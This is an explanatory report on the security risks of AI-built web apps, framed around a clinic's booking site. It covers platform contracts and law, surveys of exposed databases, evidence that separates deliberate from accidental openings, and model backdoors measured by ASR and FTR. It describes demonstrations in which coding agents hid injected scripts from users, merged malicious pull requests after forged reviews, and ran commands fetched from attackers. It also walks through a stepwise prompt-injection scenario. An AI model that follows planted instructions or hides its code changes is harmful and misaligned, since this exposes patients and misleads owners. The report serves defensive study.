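The clinic may not be allowed to put its booking site on the standard service. Lovable's terms bar customers from providing health information protected by HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and other sensitive categories of data, unless their plan or a separate agreement expressly permits it. The data processing agreement for Business and Enterprise customers contains a similar ban. A table recording why each patient is visiting would very probably fall under such a ban. If the manager stores that data there anyway, she does so at the clinic's risk and agrees to cover claims against Lovable that arise from it.

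Lovable also makes the customer solely responsible for reviewing the code its agent writes. This is a lot to ask of people who are mostly non-technical by the company's own count. Replit similarly supplies security controls and points out problems it can detect, while the customer configures the controls and fixes the app. The customer alone is responsible for providing privacy notices to end users.

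Lovable does not guarantee that its services are free of harmful code. It limits its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, except where the law forbids this. For a clinic paying $25 a month, the limit would be $300, which wouldn't pay for much of an investigation, let alone compensate the patients.

Lovable's data processing agreement requires the company to tell the customer "without undue delay" after confirming a data breach. Another version of the contract, titled *Data Processing Agreement*, set a limit of 72 hours from confirmation and let customers audit the company once a year at their own expense. Neither version covers the time before confirmation, when only the company may know that something is wrong.

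### Where the law draws the line

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes a controller, who decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. The clinic is the controller of its patients' records, and Lovable is its processor. A processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions. If it uses the data for its own purposes, under Article 28 it counts as a controller for that use and needs a legal basis.

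Lovable is therefore allowed to store a booking on its servers, because the clinic asked it to run the app. If a hidden line of code copied that booking into a marketing database, Lovable would almost certainly be breaking the law, even though it could already read the original. Fines for violating the regulation's basic principles can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

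Article 28 also requires a contract between controller and processor. Lovable's data processing agreement is for Business and Enterprise customers, so a European clinic on a cheaper plan would need to check whether the terms it accepted meet this requirement.

The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to high-risk breaches. The processor must inform the controller without undue delay. Patients deal with the clinic throughout, and Lovable's policy directs their privacy requests there.

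Under computer misuse law, the main issue is whether the person had permission. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly access data without authorisation, and in 1999 the House of Lords held that this can cover an employee who is allowed to open some accounts but opens others. The US Supreme Court read the American statute more narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer with valid access to a licence-plate database did not violate the statute by searching it in return for a bribe. A platform employee who looks up a patient out of curiosity might therefore commit a crime in Britain but not under that US law. A secret login to an app that the clinic has moved to another host is a clearer case, because the company has no permission to enter that system at all.

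Two newer EU laws deal with product security, but neither fits a generated web app well. The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", such as devices and downloadable software. Its reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from December 11, 2027. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a weakness in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

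The Act covers hosted software only if it is part of such a product, the manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and the product needs it to work. The Act probably doesn't cover the clinic's booking website, but it could cover a phone app sold to the public, along with the server functions the app relies on. The manufacturer would then usually be whoever markets the app under their own name, even if an agent wrote all of it. The platform company may have separate duties under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, including cloud providers above a certain size.

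The revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product whether the customer downloads it or uses it online, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they don't use professionally. A contract cannot exclude this liability, so terms like Lovable's would not block a claim. But a privacy violation doesn't count as damage by itself. If a backdoor exposed a patient's records but caused her none of these harms, she would have to seek compensation under the GDPR, which does cover distress. It's unclear when a platform company would be liable alongside the app owner, and no court has had the chance to decide.

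### Company interests, dishonest employees and government orders

For the company as a whole, planting backdoors would risk a lot for little gain. The Stack reported in April 2026 that Lovable was worth more than $6 billion, and much of that value depends on customers trusting it with their projects. Backdoors would endanger that trust to get data the company can mostly reach already. The evidence would also be in the source code, which customers can copy and show to anyone.

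An employee's incentives differ from the company's, because the company suffers most of the damage if the abuse is discovered. Ordinary access may be all the employee needs. In 2014 and 2015, two Twitter employees looked up users' information for Saudi Arabia through their work access, without needing to put a backdoor in Twitter's software. A US jury convicted one of them in 2022.

A backdoor appeals to an employee who expects to lose access or wants to stay out of the staff logs. Requests through a secret login would look like ordinary traffic to the clinic's app, and the login would still work after the employee left the company. An employee who could edit the standing instructions that the platform gives its model might put the same backdoor into many apps. Role limits and logs on the databases wouldn't prevent this, so the company would also have to control who can change those instructions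 and review each change.

A government order can override the company's preferences. Lovable's data processing agreement says that, as of its date, no intelligence or security service had formally requested customers' personal data. The statement doesn't cover ordinary police requests. If an intelligence or security service does ask, Lovable promises to try to redirect it to the customer and to notify the customer, unless the law forbids it. Storing the data in Europe may not keep it out of reach of American authorities. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers subject to US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it, and the company that contracts with Lovable's customers is registered in Boston.

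Such orders rarely require a backdoor, because the company can read the data and hand over a copy. Companies are more likely to be pressed to build one when they can't read the data. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the British government had secretly ordered Apple to create access to encrypted backups that Apple couldn't open. The situation would be somewhat similar if a clinic moved its database to its own servers but kept using Lovable's agent. An authority that wanted the records without the clinic's knowledge could no longer get them from Lovable's servers, and would have to ask Lovable to change the code instead.

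## Accidental exposure of user data in AI-built apps

Strangers can read personal data in thousands of AI-built apps without any secret login, because the access rules are missing or wrong. Several research groups searched the open web for such apps between March 2025 and November 2026. The share they reported as exposed ranges from about 1% to almost 95%, mainly because they counted different things.

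### Open databases

Crissy Field, a German security firm, collected 159,041 Lovable projects from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found that 34,545 of them used Supabase. Its researchers then requested records from those databases without signing in. They used the publishable key that every visitor's browser receives, and they only read data. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, 24,664 projects, or 71% of those on Supabase, returned records.

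Some of those records were probably meant to be public. The clinic's table of free slots would count towards the 71%, as would a shop's price list. The number of sites with readable email addresses is a better measure of exposed personal data. There were 7,403, or 21% of the projects on Supabase, though some of those addresses may be contact details that a business wants people to see. Other exposed records were more clearly private, including more than 1,000 passport records in one service provider's database, and more than 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles from a forum.

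Lovable had heard about the problem long before. In March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for its competitor Replit, noticed that he could read the email addresses of about 500 users of Linkable, a site built with Lovable. The next day he and a colleague scanned 1,645 apps featured on Lovable's own website. As Albergotti reported in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (2025), 170 of them, or 10%, let anyone read their users' information, including names, financial details and secret keys for AI services. Palmer and his colleague counted apps with readable data, though later articles often describe these as apps with "critical flaws".

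In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025), Palmer attributes the problem to a mismatch between the browser code and the database rules. Replit had a commercial interest in the finding, although Crissy Field's later scan supports it. The two percentages don't show whether Lovable apps got better or worse, because one sample came from a showcase and the other from a web archive.

UpGuard, another security company, looked beyond Lovable in September 2026. Its researchers listed about 300,000 web domains with signs of Supabase and tried to read a table called `users` on each. They could read tables in 16,326 databases, more than half of which held personal data, according to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*. This is about 5% of the domains, but the search could have missed data stored under other table names. When Wiz investigated Moltbook, a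 social network for AI agents, its researchers requested tables that didn't exist and got error messages hinting at the real names. About 4.75 million records were exposed there, according to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*.

UpGuard's researchers said the common factor was that AI coding agents built the sites while the humans were unaware of the settings. According to Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026), they also cautioned that some of the 16,326 databases might not belong to AI-built apps. Clubic describes one cause that would affect agents in particular. Supabase began turning on row-level security by default for tables that people create in its visual editor, but not for tables that a program creates, which is how agents usually create them. In other cases, developers had turned it on but written bad rules.

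Startups with investor funding seem to have this problem too. Modern Pentest, which sells security testing, examined 107 startups from the Y Combinator programme that had built their products with Lovable and found that 28% exposed personal data.

Access checks can also fail in server functions. The security researcher Taimur Khan found 16 flaws, six of them critical, in an education app that Lovable had showcased. According to TechRadar's *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps*, the main one was an access check written the wrong way round. In the clinic's site, the same mistake would look like this:

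```js
function maySeeAppointments(user) {
  return user === null;
}
```

A reversed access check lets in people who haven't signed in and blocks those who have. In an app that manages appointments, for example, a stranger could see the day's appointments while a signed-in receptionist would get an error. In one education app, people who hadn't logged in could read more than 18,000 user records, delete accounts, change credit balances and send bulk emails.

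### Apps that open without a login

Some apps expose data on the page itself, where anyone with the address can see it. Claroc, a firm that specialises in securing AI-built apps, studied this in November 2026 using apps made in Grok, the AI assistant from SpaceXSI (the company formed by the merger of SpaceX and xAI). Grok users can describe an app in a chat and publish it at an address, usually four random words followed by `grok.me`.

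Those words were supposed to make the address hard to guess. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* says they provide up to 38 bits of randomness, or about 275 billion combinations. With that many, finding one live app would take about seven million random guesses. Claroc didn't have to guess, because the words come before `grok.me` and so are part of the domain name, and commercial databases record the domain names that people's computers look up. Google's Gemini puts the random part after the domain, where those databases don't record it. In IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data*, a Claroc founder acknowledged that the addresses of apps on Lovable, Bolt and Replit can be found the same way as Grok's.

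According to Infobae's *Más de 35.000 aplicaciones creadas con Grok quedaron abiertas a cualquiera* (2026), Claroc tested 43,551 addresses and found 37,571 live apps, of which 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login. Most of the open apps were games, calculators and landing pages, which their owners presumably wanted people to see. Claroc estimated that one in ten (roughly 3,600 apps) contained sensitive business or personal information and that about 2% (roughly 700) held material of high or critical severity. The confirmed cases included an intensive-care patient's test results and a hospital group's list of more than 3,500 employees.

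RedAccess, an Israeli security firm, did a broader search in May 2026, but press reports disagree about what it found. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" built with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. According to PPC Land's *Vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*, WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no security and that close to 2,000 of those appeared to expose private data. The widely quoted figure of 40% is therefore a share of the unprotected apps, not everything RedAccess examined. Out of 380,000 assets, 2,000 would be about 0.5% and 5,000 about 1.3%. Axios checked several apps itself and found, among other things, a Brazilian bank's internal financial information.

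| Researchers | What they tested | What was open | Personal or sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and a colleague, March 2025 | 1,645 apps featured by Lovable | 170 (10%) | All 170 |
| RedAccess, May 2026 | 380,000 public assets from four platforms | More than 5,000 apps with almost no security | About 2,000 or 5,000, depending on the report |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 16,326 databases (5%) | More than half of the open databases |
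| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects on Supabase | 24,664 (71%) | Email addresses on 7,403 sites (21%) |
| Claroc, November 2026 | 37,571 live Grok apps | 35,578 (94.7%) | About 10% of the open apps |

All of these researchers worked for security companies or a competitor, so they had something to gain from alarming numbers. The figures in the last column are the relevant ones for the clinic's patients, and they are much lower than the headlines suggested. They are still high enough that an owner shouldn't assume the database rules work if nobody has checked them.

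### Who is responsible for the settings

The platforms mostly replied that public apps are meant to be accessible. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said owners could change an app's privacy with a single click. Wix, which owns Base44, compared an accessible app to a public web page and said the owners of two supposedly exposed apps had deliberately made them public. Both Wix and Lovable complained that RedAccess hadn't given them the addresses they needed to investigate.

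These are reasonable objections to RedAccess's numbers. A researcher who opens an app from outside often can't tell what its owner intended, and a platform can't warn the owner of an app it can't identify. But the single click that Masad described wouldn't help the clinic. Its booking site has to be public so patients can reach it, but the patients table has to stay private, and that depends on the database rules the agent wrote.

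According to Futurism, Lovable told WIRED that it provides tools for building securely but that configuration is "ultimately the creator's responsibility". Lovable told Crissy Field that the open databases were part of a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. Supabase describes security as a shared responsibility and says that more control over a technology brings more opportunities to make mistakes.

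This argument works best for a developer who chose the settings and understood them. A clinic manager who typed "only staff should see the appointments" has already decided who should have access, and the agent's job was to turn that decision into a rule. Lovable has automatically scanned apps before publication since at least June 2025 (*Secure Vibe Coding*, 2025), but the owner still has to decide what to do about the warnings and may be unable to read a database rule.

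Even people close to the product get the settings wrong. Employees of SpaceXSI and its social network X had made 24 of the open Grok apps, including a confidential sales plan and an advertising proposal for a US federal agency. SpaceXSI said its apps stay private until their creators choose to publish them, which takes several steps. Claroc replied that "Anyone with the link" was already selected when it published an app from its test account. Both statements can be true, since an app can be private until its owner presses "Publish" and accepts the preselected setting on the next screen. Semana's *Expertos advierten comportamientos inusuales en Grok* adds that the company disputed the product's name, saying the report concerned the app builder on grok.com and not Grok Build.

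Users can also misunderstand settings with labels like "public". After Lovable projects were exposed in April 2026, the company first denied a breach. It later said users' confusion about the setting was understandable, according to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*.

Platforms can prevent some of this without teaching every owner about security. When Claroc shared a test app from ChatGPT, the preselected option was "only me". Claroc suggested that SpaceXSI use the same default, make app addresses harder to discover, and warn owners whose app is connected to a database but has no login, according to *Grok Build открыл без пароля 35 578 приложений* (2026). SpaceXSI took down its employees' 24 apps after the report. Claroc said at the time that SpaceXSI hadn't taken down other customers' apps.

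### Asking for secure code

Asking for a secure app may not prevent these problems. OX Security, a software security company, asked Lovable, Base44 and Bolt to each build a simple wiki, a site whose pages visitors can edit. The Hacker News reports that all three produced the same kind of flaw, even when the prompt contained the word "secure".

The flaw was stored cross-site scripting, which lets one user save code in the app that later runs in another user's browser. In OX Security's example, the attacker adds an image whose address doesn't exist, along with code that runs if the image fails to load. The image always fails, so the code runs in every visitor's browser. If the clinic's site had this flaw, an attacker could type the HTML for such an image into the "reason for visit" box. When the receptionist opened the day's appointments, her browser would run the attacker's code, which could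 copy every booking she was allowed to see.

The test was small and covered only one kind of app. But the flaw is one of the best known in web security, so asking for a "secure" app evidently wasn't enough to make the agents check for it. Lovable's scanner caught the flaw in two out of three attempts.

Access rules specific to an organisation may be even harder for agents to get right. According to the newsletter writer Pablo Stanley, the security company Tenzai tested coding agents and found that they consistently failed at security controls and business logic, meaning an organisation's own rules. For example, the clinic may want its receptionist to see appointment times but not doctors' notes, and an agent can't infer that from the words "booking site".

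### How common flaws affect suspicion of a backdoor

Accidental exposure is so common that one open table is weak evidence that somebody left it open deliberately. Suppose, using an invented figure, that somebody deliberately left personal data open to everyone in one of every 10,000 apps. If another 2,100 of those apps expose it by accident, which is roughly the rate that Crissy Field's email count suggests, only about one in 2,100 of the openings would be deliberate. Even if deliberate openings were a hundred times more common, they would make up only about one in 22.

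Anyone who plants a deniable backdoor can therefore blame the agent, as can everyone else involved. Common flaws also make a backdoor less necessary. A criminal who wants passport numbers and doesn't care whose they are can search for open databases, as Crissy Field did, without influencing how any app is built. An open database is less useful to someone who wants one particular clinic's records for years, because that clinic's access rules may be correct, and if they aren't, other people may find the opening or the owner may close it.

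The scans can't show how many deliberate backdoors exist. The researchers sent requests that any visitor could send, which would have revealed an open table but not whether someone had left it open on purpose. Without the source code, they would have missed a login check that makes an exception for a secret code, so an app could pass every scan and still contain a backdoor.

### Signs that would still point to intent

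A feature of the code is good evidence of intent if it rarely appears by accident. The clearest example is access that only one party can use, like the access provided by the fixed code in the clinic's login check.

A more careful culprit could use a pair of cryptographic keys, signing requests with the private key and putting only the public key in the app. The public key can check a signature but can't create one, so even someone who read all the source code couldn't use the opening. Some legitimate services sign their messages to an app this way, so a reviewer would need to find out whose key it is. If nobody at the clinic can connect it to a service they use, it's hard to believe the opening is an accident.

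Passwords in an app's code are weaker evidence of a backdoor when everyone can see them. Claroc found a contractor's timesheet app that sent the passwords for 18 employee accounts, including some administrator accounts, to every visitor's browser. The exposure seems accidental, because someone planning to keep access for himself would be unlikely to publish the passwords, and the accounts belonged to the contractor's own staff.

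If the same flaw appears in many unrelated apps, a reviewer should first suspect a shared cause. OX Security got the same weakness from three different builders, and Supabase's default for tables created by programs could unintentionally leave thousands of databases open. Repetition is more suspicious when the detail is too specific to be a common mistake. If a clinic, a restaurant and a school all have the same secret login code, or all send form data to the same unfamiliar address, someone probably put it there deliberately. The reviewer would first have to rule out a shared template or package, which might contain the detail for an innocent reason. A lack of repetition doesn't clear an app, because a backdoor aimed only at the clinic wouldn't appear anywhere else.

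Code that contradicts an explicit instruction also deserves attention, especially if the instruction was specific. The agents in OX Security's test failed to write "secure" code as asked, but that word didn't tell them what to check. It would be stranger if the manager wrote "patients may read only their own appointments", the agent created that rule correctly, and a later session removed it while changing the colour of a button. Even then, the agent may have removed the rule because it was blocking a page the agent was trying to fix. The project's history and chat could show whether there was such a problem.

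The inverted check in Khan's education app doesn't look like sabotage, even though it defeated the purpose of having a login. It blocked signed-in users, and someone hiding a backdoor wouldn't want those users to notice anything wrong.

Concealment is harder to explain as carelessness. For example, the code might split an outside address into pieces that it joins only when it runs, or a function called `formatDate` might also send out patients' names. The agent's summary might mention a new button but omit a change to the database rules. One incomplete summary could be an ordinary error, but repeated omissions that hide the same security hole are much less likely to be. Reviewers should look for these signs in the source code, because build tools routinely compress the published browser code until it is barely readable.

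These signs can show that an opening was probably deliberate, but they don't identify the person behind it. The same secret code could come from an employee who changed the platform's standing instructions or from an outsider whose text the agent read while working.

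## Attackers who plant instructions in what the agent reads

An outsider can sometimes get a backdoor into the clinic's app just by planting instructions in a web page, file or comment that the agent is likely to read. This technique, called prompt injection, can work even if the model has no hidden goals and the platform company is honest. In most published demonstrations, the attack takes over the computer where the agent is working. Fewer leave hidden code in the finished product, which is what would expose the clinic's patients.

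### Why an agent follows a stranger's text

Each time the model runs, the harness sends it one long text containing the platform's standing instructions, the manager's request and whatever the tools have returned so far, such as files, error messages and web pages. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this text as a single stream with no structural boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content. The harness may label the parts, and training teaches models to respect the labels, but nothing forces them to.

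Some coding assistants make the confusion worse by presenting an attached file to the model as if the user had typed it. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that these assistants sent the file's contents in a message before the user's own, with the same role.

The agent can't just ignore outside text, because it needs that text to do the job. If the documentation for a calendar package says to add a certain line to the page, the agent should usually add it. A malicious guide also says to add a line. In both cases the manager asked only for a calendar, and a stranger supplied the details.

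### From a planted sentence to a patient's browser

Suppose the manager asks for a calendar on the booking page. An attack could go like this:

1. The agent looks for a setup guide and opens a page that an attacker wrote or edited.
2. Among the ordinary steps, the page says that every form must also load a script from an outside address.
3. The harness adds the page to the model's context, next to the manager's request.
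4. The model takes the extra step for part of the job and writes the script into the booking page.
5. The manager sees a working calendar and publishes the site. The script now runs in every patient's browser, where it can read what she types.

The same text could arrive in a project template, a spreadsheet of old bookings or a comment on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and discuss problems. It could also be in a rules file, where a project's developers keep standing instructions for the agent. The clinic's own booking form might be another way in. The agent can usually read the database, so a sentence somebody typed into the "reason for visit" box could reach the model when the manager asks why a booking looks wrong.

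The attack works only if the agent reads the planted text and follows it, and the code is still there when the app is published. The attacker may not know whose app the code ends up in, but can find out if the code loads a script from the attacker's own server. Every visit to the clinic's site then sends that server a request, which identifies the site.

### Demonstrations that put code in the product

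In September 2025 Unit 42 published a simulated attack in which researchers gave a coding assistant a small collection of posts from X and asked for a program to analyse them. One post contained a fake error message followed by instructions. The assistant wrote the program and included a function that appeared to fetch more data but would have fetched a command from the attacker's server and run it. The planted text let the assistant choose the programming language and the excuse for the function, so an attacker wouldn't need to know anything about the victim's project.

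Unit 42 described one successful attack and gave no success rate. An OECD database entry, *AI Code Assistants Exploited for Backdoor Injection and Malware Generation*, classifies the work as an AI incident, but software generated that label, and the attack had no real victim.

An earlier demonstration is closer to the clinic's situation because the product was a web page. Karliner (2025), in *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*, reported that researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in a rules file using invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. They then asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple HTML page, and the page it wrote loaded a script from an address the attacker controlled. Following the hidden instructions, Cursor didn't mention the script in its reply. The same attack worked on GitHub Copilot. According to SC Media, the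 researchers also wrote in the hidden text that the script was necessary for security and part of company policy.

A rules file stays in the project, so it affects every later session, and anyone who copies the project copies the file too. If the clinic's site started from a poisoned template, deleting the script might not help for long, because the agent could put it back the next time it edited the page.

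Another attack gets an agent to merge malicious code by showing it a fake record of harmless code. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested it on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They submitted a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a description. The description imitated the harness's record of an agent fetching the code, but showed harmless code in place of the real code. When a user asked the agent to review the change and merge it if it was safe, the agent reviewed the harmless version and merged the malicious one. All three products were vulnerable. This kind of attack is hard for filters that look for suspicious instructions to catch, because the agent is still doing what its user asked.

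*Hidden in the Comments* (2026) compared ten code-writing models on ordinary tasks and on tasks with an insecure instruction in the context, with 700 completions in each condition. Depending on the model, 1.7% to 5.1% of completions were vulnerable on ordinary tasks, compared with 77.4% to 92.3% when the context included the insecure instruction. These were code completions, so the results don't show how often a commercial agent with its own filters would comply.

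The agent often completes the user's task even when the attack succeeds. In an example from *SecPO* (2026), a user wanted a software environment repaired, and the README (a project's introductory file) contained instructions to add an unrelated helper that protects data with MD5, an outdated method. The model repaired the environment and wrote the weak helper. In one set of tests, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of the 140 successful attacks. An owner who checked only whether the app worked would have missed the attack in those 75 cases.

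### Attacks on the developer's machine

In June 2026, Hall and Engelbrecht showed in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* how an apparently clean repository could give an attacker control of a developer's computer. They asked Claude Code to get a freshly downloaded project running. The program stopped with an error message that named a setup command, and the agent ran the command to fix the error. This started a script that retrieved a second command from DNS, the internet's directory of addresses, and ran it. The second command connected the computer to the attacker's server.

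The harmful command was only in the directory entry, so someone reading the repository would not have found it, and the attacker could replace it at any time without changing the project. Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that no scanner would ever catch this seems too strong, because the script visibly ran whatever the lookup returned. A careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what would come back, although the agent did not.

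This attack added nothing to an app, but the attacker could have done that next, since a developer's account usually has access to source code and keys. A hosted builder such as Lovable runs the agent on its own computers rather than the manager's laptop, so a hijacked session would first put the project and its keys at risk.

Asking an agent to check a project for security risks can also trigger an attack. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* demonstrates this with Claude Code and Codex, which were attacked through instructions spread across the source code of a third-party library they were assessing. Both agents were in modes that let them approve many of their own actions.

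Several groups have measured how often these attacks succeed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues gave Cursor and GitHub Copilot poisoned rules files and recorded which commands the tools ran. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, put data-stealing code into 20 real projects and varied what the user asked for. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) planted instructions in emails, files and web pages. *IterInject* (2026) repeatedly rewrote its planted text based on how the agent reacted.

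| Test | Agent | Attacker's goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Cursor and GitHub Copilot, 2025 versions | Run harmful commands | 41% to 84% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Send a secret to an outside server | 8.6% when fixing a bug, 45.5% when running tests |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Hijack the current session | 23.3% of 30 cases |
| *AutoRedClaw* | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | Hijack the current session | 16.7% of 30 cases |
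| *IterInject* | Claude Code | Nine goals, from leaking text to changing files | 5 of 9 |

The rates aren't directly comparable, and the two agents in *AutoRedClaw* differed by only two cases. The variation within Zhu and colleagues' results is more informative. Agents tended to treat test files as part of the project's tooling and run them without inspecting them, whereas fixing a bug made them read the code more selectively. An attacker may therefore not need to persuade the model if the agent runs the code anyway.

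*IterInject* gives some reason to think that lasting changes, which a backdoor in an app requires, are harder to achieve than leaks. Its attacks achieved all three goals that involved leaking information, but only partly achieved each of the three that involved writing or changing files. However, the assistants in the Unit 42 and Pillar demonstrations were already writing new code for the user, and a few extra lines in it probably seem less out of place than an unrequested edit.

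Some attacks on a developer's computer can spread into the software being built. In *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), instructions in online guides led agents to write commands into a project's configuration files. The commands run later, unseen, when the developer builds or opens the project. The researchers planted them in all nine combinations of agent and code editor they tested. Developers seldom reopen a working configuration file, and they pass it on whenever they share the project.

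### Poisoned packages and agent extensions

An attacker can also poison a package and rely on the agent to install it without detecting the tampering, as could have happened with the malicious version of guardrails-ai in May 2026. That same month, someone briefly published the source code of Shai-Hulud, a framework for this kind of supply-chain attack, on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs obtained a copy and found a complete set of tools that covered nearly every technique previously attributed to a group called TeamPCP. GitHub appears to have removed the code, but other users had already copied it, so more attackers may now be able to use it.

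Planted instructions can steer an agent towards a package of this kind. *Skills* are downloadable instruction files, sometimes with scripts, that teach an agent to do a particular job. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) tested coding models with skills written to name a package of the attacker's choice, and measured how often the models used it. Small general-purpose models did so roughly 5% to 20% of the time, but some Qwen2.5-Coder models did so more than 60% of the time, and the highest rate was 87.5%.

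Malicious skills already circulate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite a study in which the security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from the largest public registries and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them, including credential theft and backdoors. Not all of those skills were deliberately malicious, but of the ones Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% combined planted instructions with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a GitHub account at least a week old, and there was no security review.

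### Attempts found on GitHub

Real attacks of this kind seem to be rare on GitHub, at least in hidden text. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub doesn't display but agents receive. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen were attempts to steal an agent's secrets, 16 to use the agent for a side task, and eight to forge its verdict on something it was checking.

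One of the 43 asked for a hidden function in Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files users' feature requests on GitHub, and the owner has a coding agent implement them. One request for a new command included hidden instructions telling the agent to make the command give the requester a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review. Only game points were at stake, but a clinic that let an agent act on patients' suggestions would give attackers the same opportunity.

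Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models that were not connected to the real projects. One small, fast model carried out 19% of the attacks. None succeeded after the researchers removed the hidden comments from the input.

The census probably misses many attempts. It covers hidden text in public GitHub items, so it leaves out web pages, private app-builder projects and visible instructions such as the error message in Hall and Engelbrecht's project. It may also overstate criminal activity, because six of the attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing.

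### Vendors' replies and fixes

Cursor told Pillar that the risk from rules files was the users' responsibility, and it maintained that position after Pillar sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub first similarly said that users must review what Copilot suggests. On May 1, 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text.

The warning helps people who look at the file on GitHub, but a manager who imports a template into an app builder might never see it. It also addresses a technique that attackers seem to use rarely. Nakibly and Babo checked the READMEs of two million popular projects and found 107 with hidden text directed at AI agents, most of it harmless. Of these, 105 hid the text in HTML comments, which use ordinary characters, and only one used invisible Unicode. Removing HTML comments before the agent reads a file would be more useful, though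 it would also delete the hidden notes that some projects write for their own agents.

Other fixes blocked specific attack routes. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let planted text make Claude Code leak keys through DNS requests without asking the user. Anthropic fixed it in early June 2025. A year later, Hall and Engelbrecht used DNS the other way, to bring a command in. Google has patched flaws in Gemini CLI and added several layers of defence, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026).

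Training has helped against familiar attacks. Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in simulated office tasks such as email and banking. With no extra defences, only 0.2% of 935 standard planted instructions succeeded. But when the researchers forged trusted details, such as the sender of a message, 49.1% of 108 attacks succeeded. A filter designed to detect prompt injection caught none of the 108. One system stopped them all by tracking where each piece of data came from, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports.

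In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Codex warned users more often when their requests included security rules. But the rules did not clearly reduce the number of successful attacks, often because the warning came after the malicious code had run.

Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all asked the user for permission before merging Choi and colleagues' malicious pull request, but the merge looked safe because the reasoning they showed relied on the forged review. Unit 42 advises users to examine any suggested code before running it. That could have helped a developer who opened the pull request outside the agent, but not an owner who can't read code.

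## Models trained or altered to write unsafe code

Someone who can change the model doesn't have to plant instructions in what the agent reads. A filter or a careful person might find the text used in a prompt injection. Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes, and nobody can read those the way a programmer reads source code. The clinic's manager may not even know which model her app builder uses.

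These attacks work well in laboratories, but there is much less evidence of them in models that people use. The best-known suspected case is DeepSeek-R1, which reportedly writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Tibet. The company that reported this doubts that anyone intended it.

### Trigger, payload and two probabilities

A model backdoor has a trigger, which can be a word, a date or a file name, and a payload, which is what the model produces when the trigger is present. If a model leaves out a database's row-level rule whenever a request contains the word "clinic", that word is the trigger and the database without the rule is the payload.

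Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, measure a model backdoor with two probabilities. The attack success rate (ASR) is the chance that the model delivers the payload when the trigger is present. The false-trigger rate (FTR) is the chance that it delivers the payload when the trigger is absent:

ASR = Pr( f(τ(x)) = π(y) )

FTR = Pr( f(x) = π(y) )

In this notation, f is the altered model, x is an ordinary input and y is the proper response to it. τ(x) is x with the trigger added, and π(y) is the response the attacker wants instead of y. If the altered model omits the rule from 96 of 100 clinic projects, its ASR is 96%. If it omits the rule from 2 of 100 other projects, its FTR is 2%.

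An attacker wants a high attack success rate (ASR) and a false trigger rate (FTR) close to zero, because every false trigger risks discovery. On a platform with a million new projects a week, an FTR of 0.1% would put the payload into about 1,000 projects a week that the attacker wasn't targeting. Somebody would probably notice a fixed login code in those projects. A missing database rule would be safer for the attacker because it would look like a common mistake.

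### From code suggestions to tool calls

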